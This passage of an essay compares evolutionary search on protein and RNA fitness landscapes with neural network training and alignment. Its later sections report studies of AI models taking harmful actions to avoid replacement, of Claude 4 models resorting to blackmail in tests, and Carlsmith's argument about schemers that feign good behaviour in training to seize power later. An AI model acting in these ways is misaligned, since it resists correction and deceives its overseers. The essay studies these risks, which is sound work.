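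They propose that evolution avoids these search times through a "regeneration process", repeatedly producing new starting sequences a few mutations from the target. Gene duplication could do this, since a working gene can keep producing spare copies as long as selection preserves the original. Starting close is not enough by itself. If the target is a single sequence of 1,000 bases and the starting sequence has two wrong, about 1,500 mutations lead away from the target for every one that leads closer. A search from there reaches the target in two steps only about once in 4.5 million attempts, and a failed search usually moves farther from the target.

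A billion fresh starts, however, would give about 220 successes. In general, Chatterjee and colleagues proved that for a sequence of *L* bases, *L* to the power *k* + 1 searches are enough when each begins *k* mutations from the target, even without selection. This number is polynomial in *L* but grows exponentially with *k*. For 1,000 bases, it is 10⁹ searches from two mutations away and 10³³ from ten.

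The biologist Claus Wilke objected that this explains very little. In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), he argues that the long search times follow from assuming wide flat valleys, and that the regeneration process simply drops this assumption by putting the target nearby. He thinks Chatterjee et al.'s paper amounts to the tautology that evolution succeeds on landscapes where it can succeed. He considers the main open problem to be the empirical question of how close together different high-fitness variants are.

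Wilke is right that the theorems can't show what real landscapes look like. But they go beyond saying that evolution needs a suitable landscape, by showing how distance, repeated starts and the strength of selection trade off against one another. They also limit what one can conclude from Miller's search times for proteins, which come from a formula fitted to Chatterjee and colleagues' results for flat landscapes.

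### Climbs that take too long

A fitness landscape can be hard to climb even if it has a single peak and an upward step from everywhere else. Suppose three sites can each be 0 or 1, and fitness rises by one at each step in this order: 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. Every sequence except the last has a fitter neighbour, so a population can't get stuck below the peak. The peak, 100, is one change from the start, but a population that happens to take the listed route visits the other seven sequences first. With 50 sites, the same construction allows a climb of about 10¹⁵ steps to a peak that is still one change from the start.

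Computer scientists know this construction as the Klee–Minty cube. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024) uses it to separate whether a search ends in a good place from whether it gets there quickly. If the best version of each site never depends on the others, a climb takes at most as many steps as there are sites. If sites interact in pairs and the network of interactions has no loops, a climb over *n* sites takes at most *n*(*n* + 1)/2 steps, or 500,500 for 1,000 sites. On some landscapes with more complex interactions, taking any improvement at random leads quickly to the peak, while always taking the largest improvement takes exponentially long.

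Kaznatcheev had already applied this kind of analysis to evolution in a 2019 paper in *Genetics*. According to the University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, he argued that interactions between genes can prevent any evolutionary process from reaching even a local fitness peak in polynomial time. The population then keeps adapting, and selection slowly weakens as the remaining improvements get smaller. He suggested that this could explain why bacteria in long experiments keep getting fitter.

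Even simple interactions between sites can make a climb very long. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) describes a landscape with sites in groups of eight, where each group is connected only to its neighbours in a chain and no interaction involves more than three sites. From one particular start, every uphill route is exponentially long, so no way of choosing among improvements makes the climb short. This has been proved, whereas the wider claim that no fast method of any kind can find a local peak on every landscape relies on an assumption that most researchers believe but nobody has proved.

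Real populations cannot complete a climb of this length, because each step has to raise fitness by enough for selection to favor it. In a population of 10⁸ bacteria, chance outweighs any advantage much smaller than one in 10⁸. If each of 10¹⁵ steps gave just that advantage, total fitness would rise by a factor of about e to the power of ten million, which no organism could achieve. Long before then, the remaining improvements must become too small for selection to act on. A maze can therefore keep a population from the best possible sequence, but the population still improves, so whether it reaches a given target depends on whether that target is the best sequence or only a good one.

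### The order of five mutations

In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins* (2006), Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues studied TEM beta-lactamase, the enzyme in Axe's experiment. Five mutations to this enzyme together increase bacterial resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime about 100,000-fold. The mutations can arise in any order, so there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible routes to having all five. The team built all 32 combinations of the mutations and measured the resistance of each, which covered every step of every route.

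Resistance rises at every step in only 18 of the 120 orders. Each of the other 102 includes at least one mutation that doesn't raise it at that point. For example, the mutation G238S raises resistance from 0.088 to 1.4 micrograms per millilitre. Adding M182T then raises it to 32, but M182T on its own doesn't raise resistance. This is because G238S helps the enzyme break down cefotaxime but makes it less stable, and M182T is useful only for restoring that lost stability.

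Every combination except the best one has at least one mutation that improves it, so a population never gets stuck. If one order is closed, it takes another. The 102 closed orders out of 120 therefore don't mean that evolution fails 102 times out of 120. That conclusion assumes a population picks an order at random, which is the same mistake as assuming evolution picks a sequence at random.

The closed routes make evolution more predictable. If larger improvements are more likely to take over, two of the 18 open routes account for half of all outcomes. Weinreich and colleagues concluded that the evolution of proteins may be quite repeatable. But their experiment covers only five mutations, chosen because they work well together, so it can't show how often evolution would find such a set. It also leaves out detours through other mutations.

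Much longer routes exist, at least in computer models. *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* describes a search for paths between two beta-lactamases that differ at 163 positions. When the changes came in random order, the model predicted poor intermediates. A guided search found ten paths on which the predicted quality stayed between that of the two enzymes. The random paths alone would have given the false impression that no such route existed. However, the paths only had to preserve function, not improve it, and the results are model predictions, not measurements of living bacteria. A population evolving blindly would also lack the guidance that the search had.

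### Many peaks that are easy to climb

Biologists long expected populations to get stuck on landscapes with many peaks, because reaching a higher peak would mean passing through less fit variants, which selection removes. Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues tested this in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), using the *E. coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. They varied nine bases, which specify three neighbouring amino acids, creating nearly all 4⁹ = 262,144 possible versions. They then grew the bacteria with trimethoprim and measured how the share of each version changed.

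About 93% of the versions didn't work. The working versions and their non-working neighbours formed a connected landscape of 135,178 versions. It had 514 peaks, roughly as many as a landscape of random fitness values would have. Of these peaks, 408 were less fit than the natural gene and only 74 had high fitness. Choosing a peak at random would give a high one about 14% of the time, but more than 75% of simulated populations reached one.

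The high peaks are easier to reach because many more uphill routes lead to them. The typical high peak can be reached from 93,597 versions, or 69% of the landscape, and the typical low peak from only 28. The routes are also short, averaging 6.65 mutations, compared with 6.06 if there were no obstacles. About 1 in 1,800 versions is a high peak, so bringing three quarters of populations to one amounts to about ten bits of selection.

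Papkou and colleagues left out non-working versions whose neighbours also fail, because selection has nothing to act on there. Nearly half of all versions fell outside the connected landscape they analysed. Their result therefore shows that populations climb well once they can reach working variants, but not how they would cross regions where no nearby version works. It also covers only nine bases, so no version is more than nine changes from any other, whereas a whole gene could contain much longer valleys.

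The outcome was also much less predictable than in Weinreich's experiment. Most populations could reach several of the high peaks, and which one they climbed depended on chance. So a population can be very likely to reach some good solution even if it is unlikely to reach any particular one.

Connected variants help the search even when they are equally fit. Ferrada and Wagner found that the sequences around one protein tend to include different functions from those around a distant protein, even when the two proteins have the same structure. A population that drifts through working variants can therefore come within one or two mutations of functions it could not have reached before. This extends Maynard Smith's condition that a working protein must have enough working neighbours. Those neighbours keep the population alive while it moves, and they also bring it closer to new functions.

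### Evolution of whole genomes

Evolution can find useful changes even in a heavily reduced genome. *Evolution of a minimal cell* (Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on a bacterium from which engineers had removed nearly every gene it could live without, leaving 493. The removals had cut its fitness by more than half compared with the bacterium it came from. After 2,000 generations of evolution, it had regained the lost fitness.

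The experiment is good evidence that a stripped-down genome can still have many improvements close by. It is weaker evidence about distant targets, because the bacterium started with everything it needed to live and didn't have to find a new function, and selection favoured each small gain in growth.

A new function appeared in an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988. He started twelve populations of *E. coli* from nearly identical cells and gave them a little glucose every day. Their food also contained a lot of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. A cell that could use it would have a rich food supply to itself. After about 31,500 generations, one population had evolved this ability.

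The delay might have occurred because the necessary mutation was extremely rare from the start, or because earlier mutations first had to make it possible. Lenski's laboratory had frozen samples throughout the experiment, so Blount, Borland and Lenski could restart evolution from different points (*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli*, 2008). They found no citrate users among 8.4 × 10¹² cells of the original strain, or among 9 × 10¹² cells descended from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate users more readily, which suggests that an important preparatory change had happened by generation 20,000.

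The decisive mutation copied a stretch of DNA and placed a gene for a citrate transporter next to a switch active in oxygen. The ability to use citrate was weak at first, and further changes improved it. So selection could refine the ability once it existed, but the population had reached the right starting point partly by accident. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, 2018) reviews experiments of this kind, which replay evolution on a small scale to separate chance from what selection makes likely.

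How long this took also depended on the conditions. In a 2016 study, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich kept *E. coli* for long periods with citrate as the main food left, and obtained citrate users within 12 to 100 generations. Lenski's bacteria got fresh glucose every day, so a cell with a slight ability to use citrate gained little before the next transfer. *E. coli* could evolve the ability in both experiments, but selection favoured its early stages much more strongly in the 2016 study. The 31,500 generations it took in Lenski's experiment are therefore weak evidence about how long it must take under other conditions.

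### What gradient descent shares

A step-by-step search can reach a very rare target if selection favours partial solutions strongly enough to outweigh chance, if working variants form routes of manageable length to the target, and if the search starts close enough to the target for the number of attempts it gets. These conditions can partly make up for one another. Strong selection allows a more distant start, and many fresh starts can replace selection over a short distance.

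Training a language model to predict text meets the first condition unusually well. If the model raises the probability of the correct next word from 1% to 2%, its score improves even though it still usually guesses wrong. Post-training often meets the condition less well. If the reward depends only on whether a finished proof or program passes a check, a near miss gets no reward. In 10,000 attempts, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 will have about ten successes for training to reinforce, but one that succeeds once in 10¹² will probably have none.

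Gradient descent fails on some problems even when it receives a score for every example. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained networks to report whether an odd or even number of inputs in a hidden group were switched on. With about 30 inputs, training made no visible progress, because nothing short of the full answer improved the score. Even a network that has identified all but one of the group's members does no better than guessing. Yet there are only 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible groups, so the target was far more common than most of the proteins that evolution has found.

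The second condition also seems to hold for large networks, at least where the target is a high training score. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 2015 that poor local minima, the equivalent of low fitness peaks, are rarely a problem in practice. Training usually reaches solutions of similar quality wherever it starts. This is partly because training gets stuck only where no small change to the weights reduces the error, and with millions of weights, some small change usually does.

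Good solutions also connect to one another. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018), Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues found simple curves between the weights of separately trained networks along which accuracy stayed nearly constant. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues found similar paths in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018). These paths resemble the networks of working proteins, but the researchers had to search for them, and an ordinary training run wouldn't necessarily follow one.

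Pre-training moves the starting point closer to the target. A model that has learned to write working code is much closer to solving a hard programming problem than a network with random weights. Developers can also return to the same pre-trained model as often as they like and train it in different ways. This is similar to the regeneration process, with saved weights in place of a gene that keeps producing duplicates.

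The theory of long climbs applies less directly to gradient descent. In Kaznatcheev and Volgering's landscapes, each site is either on or off, and only one site changes at a time. Gradient descent adjusts millions of weights together by tiny amounts, so it can move in directions that such a search can't. The theorems concern the worst landscapes a mathematician can construct, so gradient descent's success on large networks doesn't contradict them.

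A more important difference is in the target. Training readily reaches high scores, but if two goals lead to the same behaviour on every training example, they score the same, so the score can't guide training from one to the other, however strongly it guided training towards a high score.

Evolution and gradient descent behave differently where small changes don't affect the score. Mutation keeps changing a population even without selection, and the population drifts towards the most numerous kinds of sequence, as in Chatterjee and colleagues' model. Gradient descent has no slope to follow there, so it tends to leave the weights where they are, apart from the effects of random variation between examples and any separate rule that shrinks the weights. When two goals score equally well, the network's starting point and its route to a high score may therefore matter more than how many goals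 of each kind there are.

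## Whether evolution finds a named target or whatever lies near its start

Biologists counted haemoglobin and beta-lactamase as successes only after evolution had produced them. Someone can therefore accept that evolution has found rare proteins and still doubt that selection would find one chosen in advance. This doubt matters for AI because people decide before training begins which goals would be acceptable.

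### Reading the record with hindsight

Intelligent-design writers often calculate the chance of one particular mutation or protein. Sandwalk (2016), a biology blog, responds by comparing evolution to a lottery, in which any particular person is extremely unlikely to win the jackpot, yet somebody wins every few weeks. But this comparison also weakens evolution as a counterexample to the argument that aligned AI goals are too rare to hit. If evolution works like a lottery, its record shows only that it could reach some working proteins, not that it could reach one chosen in advance.

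Experiments by the biologist Joe Thornton help separate the two cases. His team studied the glucocorticoid receptor, a protein that responds to the hormone cortisol and descends from one that responded to a different hormone. Some of the mutations behind the change would, on their own, have damaged the ancestral protein. Others had no visible effect but allowed the protein to tolerate the damaging ones, so they had to arise by chance before selection could act. Later mutations made the change hard to undo. When the team put the ancestral amino acids back at the key positions of a later receptor, the protein no longer tolerated them.

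Michael Behe, an intelligent-design writer, took this as evidence that evolution can't achieve more than tiny changes. Thornton replied in a letter that Zimmer (2009) published in *The Blind Locksmith Continued*. He agreed that the receptor was unlikely to return to its old sequence and shape, because selection alone wouldn't push it through the neutral steps on the way. But he argued that Behe had confused the old form with the old function, and that the experiments gave no reason to think the receptor couldn't regain that function by a different route. Laboratory selection had already made related receptors sensitive to new hormones, partly through mutations that evolution hadn't used.

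The hindsight objection is strong when the target is one particular sequence, but much weaker when the target is a function, because many sequences may perform the same function.

### How little of the space natural proteins occupy

Isakova and colleagues measured how far natural proteins have spread from where they began, using thousands of protein families from vertebrates and bacteria. A family consists of proteins in different species that descend from one ancestral protein. For each family, the researchers counted the differences between every pair of members and looked at how fast the number of pairs grows with the number of differences.

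The growth rate gives the dimension of the region the family fills. For points scattered along a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of pairs within it. On a surface the number quadruples, and in a solid it rises eightfold. In general, the number of pairs grows as *r* to the power *D*, where *r* is the distance and *D* the dimension. If *r*ₘₐₓ is the largest distance between two members, *r*ₘₐₓ to the power *D* estimates the region's volume, which is roughly the number of sequences in it.

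Suppose the most distant members of a family differ at 100 positions and *D* is 5. The region then holds about 100⁵, or 10¹⁰, sequences. A chain with about 7.7 completely free positions would allow as many sequences, since 20 to the power 7.7 is about 10¹⁰. Isakova and colleagues call this equivalent number of free positions the effective dimension and use it to compare families.

A protein of 300 amino acids could have an effective dimension in the hundreds if selection were weak. Some of the natural families had an effective dimension of about 1, and only a few exceeded 10. The dimension is low even though members of the same family often differ at many positions, because the differences follow a few lines of descent and most combinations remain untried.

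### Separating selection from common descent

The dimension could stay low because selection rejects most changes, because interactions between mutations close off routes, or because relatives inherit most of their sequence from a common ancestor. Isakova and colleagues compared these explanations by simulating protein families in which every change was either allowed or forbidden. They varied the share of amino acids allowed at any moment, how many changes switched between allowed and forbidden after each mutation, and the shape of the family tree.

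Stricter selection lowered the dimension, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. It could account for a family with a dimension of 1 instead of 2, but not for one with 2 instead of 200. Interactions blocked many changes in the short run, but over longer periods they let a protein use amino acids it couldn't have tolerated before. At realistic strengths, they didn't reduce the dimension much either.

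The family tree mattered more. The dimension rose when all the members branched directly from the ancestor and evolved separately, but it stayed far below the theoretical maximum. It reached the maximum only when Isakova and colleagues ignored descent and drew working sequences uniformly. The separately evolving members differ from a uniform draw in having started from the same sequence, so the researchers concluded that the single starting point is by far the largest limit on the dimension. In the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology's press release *Identifying the limits of protein evolution*, Isakova says the limit itself isn't necessarily surprising but its scale is remarkable.

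DnaA is a protein that bacteria need to start copying their DNA. Its hypothetical space of working sequences contains 10³⁶ more sequences than its relatives occupy in the Enterobacterales, an order of bacteria. The Gammaproteobacteria, a larger group whose common ancestor lived about 1.5 billion years ago, have explored on average about 10⁻⁶⁴ of the hypothetical working space of their protein families. Bacteria and archaea together have explored only about 10⁸ times as much over about four billion years.

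The effect of the starting point weakens with time, but very slowly. Since the last common ancestor of all life, each position in a protein has changed about once on average. In the simulations, the dimension came close to that of a uniform draw after about nine changes per position. At the past rate, that would take about 36 billion years, far longer than the Sun will keep Earth habitable.

These figures compare real proteins with a model's estimate of the working space. The model assumes that a change is as likely to be tolerated far from a natural protein as close to one. Isakova and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and say it makes the working space look too large. They still think the 10³⁶ sequences must include very many working versions of DnaA, and they compare this to inferring intelligent life elsewhere from the number of planets. That is plausible, but the number of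 sequences can't establish it, because if fewer than one in 10³⁶ worked, there might be none.

The estimate for the Gammaproteobacteria also falls from 10⁻⁶⁴ to 10⁻³³⁸ if the calculation leaves out interactions between mutations, so both figures are model-dependent estimates rather than measurements. The ranking of the three causes is firmer, because it doesn't require knowing the exact size of the working space. But the uniform draws came from a space without interactions, where every combination of allowed amino acids works. If most distant combinations fail in real proteins, the starting point has kept evolution away from fewer working sequences than the simulations suggest. Isakova and colleagues also acknowledge that distant relatives are hard to align accurately and that their simulated trees leave out extinction and the transfer of genes between species.

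### The argument that life has already looked almost everywhere

Dryden and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2008. They argued that life may have explored all of the sequence space that matters for function, and that chance therefore plays no role in which kinds of protein exist. On this view, evolution would produce similar proteins if it started again, and its starting point hardly matters.

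Dryden and colleagues estimated that life has tried between 4 × 10²¹ and 4 × 10⁴³ sequences. The upper limit would cover all 20³³ (about 9 × 10⁴²) sequences of 33 amino acids. They considered chains this short because perhaps only a third of the positions in a protein of 100 amino acids have to be specified. One of their examples is a group of bacterial enzymes that attach chemical marks to DNA. Each has a section of about 150 amino acids that recognises a short stretch of DNA, usually three to six bases. Biologists know thousands of these sections, and their sequences have almost nothing in common.

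Part of the disagreement arises because Isakova and colleagues count sequences, while Dryden and colleagues count kinds of sequence that differ in structure or function. A family could have an astronomical number of untried versions that all fold and work like the known ones. Life would then have left nearly every sequence untried without missing any new structure or function.

The two groups disagree about whether the unexplored space contains new functions. Isakova and colleagues think it may contain the vast majority of useful ones, but their simulations can't show this because they model changes only as allowed or forbidden. Dryden and colleagues rely on the claim that the exact identity of most amino acids doesn't matter. That may be nearly true for simple folds but is doubtful for demanding enzymes. Axe's replacements all kept the pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling positions,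 yet very few of them worked.

Protein evolution probably also had more than one starting point, with many families arising separately, perhaps by joining smaller pieces. Isakova and colleagues think it improbable that one ancestral sequence gave rise to all the different proteins in the last common ancestor, because the half billion years available were too short. Simple folds may not have been hard to find. *Recent advances in the study of the protein universe and its evolution*, a forum post, quotes a study in which simulated evolution turned random sequences into stable folds, sometimes after as few as 0.2 replacements per position, or 20 changes in a chain of 100 amino acids.

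### Functions chosen before the search

Directed evolution tests the hindsight objection because the experimenter chooses the target first. Currin, Swainston and colleagues (2014) review the method in *Synthetic biology for the directed evolution of protein biocatalysts*. The experimenter decides what the enzyme should do and picks a starting protein, then makes many altered versions, measures how well each one performs, keeps the better ones and repeats. Laboratories have improved many enzymes this way, so selection can reach a target named in advance.

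Selection is also more precise in the laboratory than in nature. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, whose success often depends only weakly on how fast one enzyme works. An experimenter can select directly for the enzyme's speed, or for speed and resistance to heat together. The experimenter also controls the mutation rate and can keep an inferior version that might give rise to a better one.

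The choice of starting protein limits what the search can reach. A protein of 300 amino acids has 5,700 versions with one substitution, about 16 million with two and about 30 billion with three. A laboratory may be able to test every version with one substitution, but it can rarely test every version with three. Experimenters therefore usually begin with a protein that already has some of the activity they want. Keefe and Szostak had no such protein when they looked for ATP binding, but they could search trillions of random proteins.

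Selection can fail if it starts from an unsuitable protein. Rigby and colleagues, quoted in the science review Inference, tried to make ribitol dehydrogenase, an enzyme that acts on the sugar alcohol ribitol, work on the related compound xylitol instead. They concluded that their enzyme couldn't evolve the new preference through single mutations under continuous selection. They had named a reasonable function and selected for it, but they found no usable path to it from that enzyme.

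Even in the successful experiments, experimenters select for a function, not a particular sequence. An experimenter who wanted one particular chain of 300 amino acids couldn't find it by selecting for activity, because selection would stop at any version that was active enough. Directed evolution therefore answers the hindsight objection for functions but not for sequences.

In nature, no experimenter names a target in advance, but repeated evolution partly makes up for that. Biologists can treat a solution that has already evolved as the target and ask whether unrelated lineages reach it too. Powered flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. Antarctic fish and Arctic cod independently evolved nearly identical proteins that keep their blood from freezing.

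Enzymes provide similar evidence. In Ferrada and Wagner's survey, about one in seven enzyme functions had more than one known structure. Enzymes with unrelated structures probably didn't inherit their shared function from a common ancestor, so evolution probably found many of these functions more than once. But repetition is far from guaranteed. Most of the functions in the survey had only one known structure, and only one of Lenski's twelve populations of *E. coli* evolved the ability to use citrate. Lists of repeated solutions also leave out every useful function that has never evolved.

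### Pre-training as the starting point

Like the experimenter, AI developers decide what behaviour they want before they train a system, and some companies publish long documents that describe it. They also aim at something like a function, since many different settings of the weights could produce acceptable behaviour. Directed evolution is therefore a closer parallel to alignment than the history of life is. The main difference is that a chemist can measure an enzyme's activity directly, whereas developers can only observe what a system does in the situations they test.

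Their search begins with a network that has learned mostly from human text. Gyges takes this as a reason for optimism. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested how much the starting network affects what later training produces.

The clearest evidence that the starting point matters comes from language models trained to solve mathematics problems. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on different mixtures of worked solutions, written in several recognisable styles. They then gave every model the same reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each model soon wrote almost entirely in one of the styles it had seen in pre-training.

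After pre-training on one mixture of data, 62% of the model's first solutions were in one style of computer code and 28% were in another, more accurate style. Reinforcement learning moved the model to the more accurate style. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of the less accurate style in the pre-training data. The new model began with similar proportions, but the same reinforcement learning moved it to the less accurate style, and its final score was lower. In most of their other runs, the model settled on the better style. But the same reward led to different results from different starting networks, and the model's first solutions didn't predict which style it would settle on.

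Reinforcement learning often makes existing abilities more reliable. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which pre-trained models, given enough attempts at each problem, often solved as many problems as models with further training. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning also taught models to use different strategies from their pre-training data for different types of problem. Models in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) built new strategies, but only if pre-training had taught them to link simple steps into short chains. A model that had seen the simple steps about as often, but not linked together, did much worse. The pre-trained network had to supply something for selection to improve, like a protein with a little of the desired activity.

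### Pre-training on stories about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to alignment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the same general text but varied what the models read about AI. They gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate fell to 31% when they filtered out most discussion of AI, and to 9% when they added documents about AIs that behave well, which made up about 1% of the training data.

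A network trained on human text isn't automatically close to good behaviour, because people also write about machines that deceive and rebel. But a small amount of well-chosen text moved the starting point a long way, and much of the effect remained after identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on this text chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, a model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Perhaps later training can correct a bad habit more easily when the model represents it clearly.

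Tice and colleagues tested their models with multiple-choice questions and did not use reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a larger model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini, on their documents and then applying reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The documents still affected answers to similar multiple-choice questions. In more realistic conversations and tasks, the models trained on documents about good AIs and bad AIs mostly behaved alike. On a test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about bad AIs did better.

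Other experiments found larger and more lasting effects when the documents explained the values that developers wanted. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second copy's to a liking for American things. Both copies then learned from identical examples, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American political views.

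Li and colleagues also tested agents that could take harmful actions to avoid being replaced. Documents about the intended values, followed by examples of good conduct, cut one model's rate of misconduct from 68% to 5% and another's from 54% to 7%. Neither the documents nor the examples alone reduced misconduct nearly as much.

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that the starting network still influences behavior in situations that later training barely covered. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests. Most of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas the tests had them act as agents with software tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the models fell back on what pre-training had taught them to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. Misconduct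 was more common when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's intended values and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind lasted through reinforcement learning.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later training can undo such a start. Their models assigned crews to imaginary trading voyages. They first trained some models on documents about following a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about choosing the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both principles gave the same answer. When the principles later conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

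Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that contradicted the documents. In the first group, the share of choices that followed the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and in the second, the share that went to the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. The models that had stopped following the charter could still describe it and said they preferred rules to profit. In a test with another model, the charter documents raised the share of choices that followed the charter by 34 percentage points after training on examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

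The task was artificial, most conditions had only one training run, and AI companies may have better methods. But the result fits the protein simulations, in which the influence of the starting sequence faded as changes built up. The starting point's influence faded much faster here because the contrary examples pushed the network in one direction instead of letting it drift. Starting with a network close to good behaviour gives developers an advantage when later training leaves the choice of behaviour open, but they can lose it if even a small part of that training favours something else.

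## What decides between outcomes that are rewarded equally

About 10⁹⁶ sequences would fold like the bacterial protein OmpA, and selection for that fold couldn't decide between them. Training leaves similar choices open. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, for example, thousands of training examples rewarded following a charter just as much as hiring the cheapest crew.

When selection rewards several outcomes equally, something else has to decide between them, and it might be how many outcomes of each kind there are. If nine tenths of the outcomes that survive selection share some property, perhaps the result will have that property nine times out of ten. Anyone who counts survivors, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in their barn-painting example, already accepts that selection works.

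### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) makes such an argument about schemers, AIs that behave well in training in order to gain power later for goals of their own. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, a limited stretch of activity that training scores. A model could score highly because it wants gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. It could also be a schemer that wants as many paperclips as possible over all of time, and collects coins because a low score might lead training to change its goal.

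Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to score highly. A schemer could want paperclips, staples, happiness or almost anything else in the long term, as long as scheming is a good way to get it. In this sense, more of the high-scoring models are schemers. According to the strict counting argument, training will therefore probably produce a schemer, other things being equal.

Carlsmith puts more weight on what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score highly, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is good reason to think training avoids it. He admits that this version is informal and unprincipled.

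Both versions assume that the model understands it is in training, cares about what happens after the episode, and expects a high score now to help it gain power later. Carlsmith thinks advanced systems may well meet the first condition but is much less sure about the others. One of his doubts is that training rewards different schemers' goals equally. A scheming model that wants paperclips behaves the same in training as one that wants staples, so its goal could drift from one to the other, and scheming would then fail to protect the goal that motivated it.

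Evolution's success in finding working proteins doesn't directly answer Carlsmith's argument, because useless proteins correspond to networks that score badly, and he accepts that training eliminates those. He himself raises the usual objection to counting arguments, which is that people build cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't a car. The relevant comparison from biology is which of many working forms evolution settles on.

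Carlsmith hesitates to accept the strict version because training may favour one whole class of models. He compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner. Even if Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a Mexican restaurant could be the better guess if he prefers Mexican food.

He also gives an example with 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the remaining possibilities, 100 extra steps could overcome that imbalance, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. But this works only if those steps favour non-schemers, and equal rewards don't select for either kind of goal.

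### How often mutation produces a form

Biologists have studied a similar choice in RNA, a chain built from four kinds of unit. Some RNA molecules act directly in the cell, and their function depends on how the chain folds back and pairs with itself. Software can predict this pairing from the order of the units, so researchers can examine millions of possible molecules.

Many sequences fold into the same form. If single mutations connect these sequences, the sequences make up a neutral network, and a population can drift through it without changing form. Some forms have far more sequences than others. Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021) report in *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* that the most common form of a 20-unit chain has about ten billion times as many sequences as the rarest. For 100-unit chains, the estimated gap is more than 50 orders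 of magnitude.

In *The Arrival of the Frequent* (2014), Schaper and Louis started populations on one neutral network and measured how long mutation took to produce other forms. A form's typical waiting time was inversely proportional to how often mutations from that network produced it. They estimated that waiting times in their RNA model ranged over about ten orders of magnitude.

They then made two alternative forms fitter than the original. The more frequent form was much more likely to take over, even when the rarer one was much fitter. The rarer form often arrived too late or never arrived.

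A hypothetical case shows how frequency and fitness combine. Suppose mutation produces form A once in 1,000 generations and form B once in a million. A gives its carriers a 1% fitness advantage, and B gives them 10%. A new variant with a small advantage *s* has a roughly 2*s* chance of surviving the early generations, when bad luck can eliminate it. That is 2% for A and 20% for B. An A that survives this period therefore arises about every 50,000 generations, and a B that does so about every five million, so A comes first about 99 times in 100. B's greater fitness reduces its disadvantage from a thousandfold to a hundredfold. If the two were equally fit, the disadvantage would remain a thousandfold.

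Frequency can't make a harmful form successful, and it matters less when a population is so large that mutation produces both forms all the time. The population's current network also limits which forms the next mutation can produce. Schaper and Louis found forms that were common across the whole sequence space but that no single mutation from the population's network could produce.

Dingle and colleagues tested whether these frequencies predict the RNA found in nature. They generated random sequences of six lengths, predicted how each would fold, and sorted the results into broad shapes. They then predicted and sorted the folds of natural RNA from a large database in the same way. Natural selection played no part in generating the random sequences, yet they included 224 of the 225 natural shapes. The most common shapes among the random sequences also tended to be the most common in nature.

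| Length of chain | Random sequences | Natural shapes | Natural shapes found at random | Possible shapes (approximate) | Correlation of frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 million | 18 | 18 | 10⁴ | 0.92 |
| 55 | 5 million | 63 | 63 | 10⁷ | 0.93 |
| 70 | 1 million | 16 | 16 | 10⁶ | 0.94 |
| 85 | 1 million | 25 | 24 | 10⁸ | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1 million | 35 | 35 | 10⁹ | 0.95 |
| 126 | 1 million | 68 | 68 | 10¹² | 0.92 |

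(The team described shapes in finer detail for the two shortest lengths, so the number of possible shapes doesn't rise steadily.)

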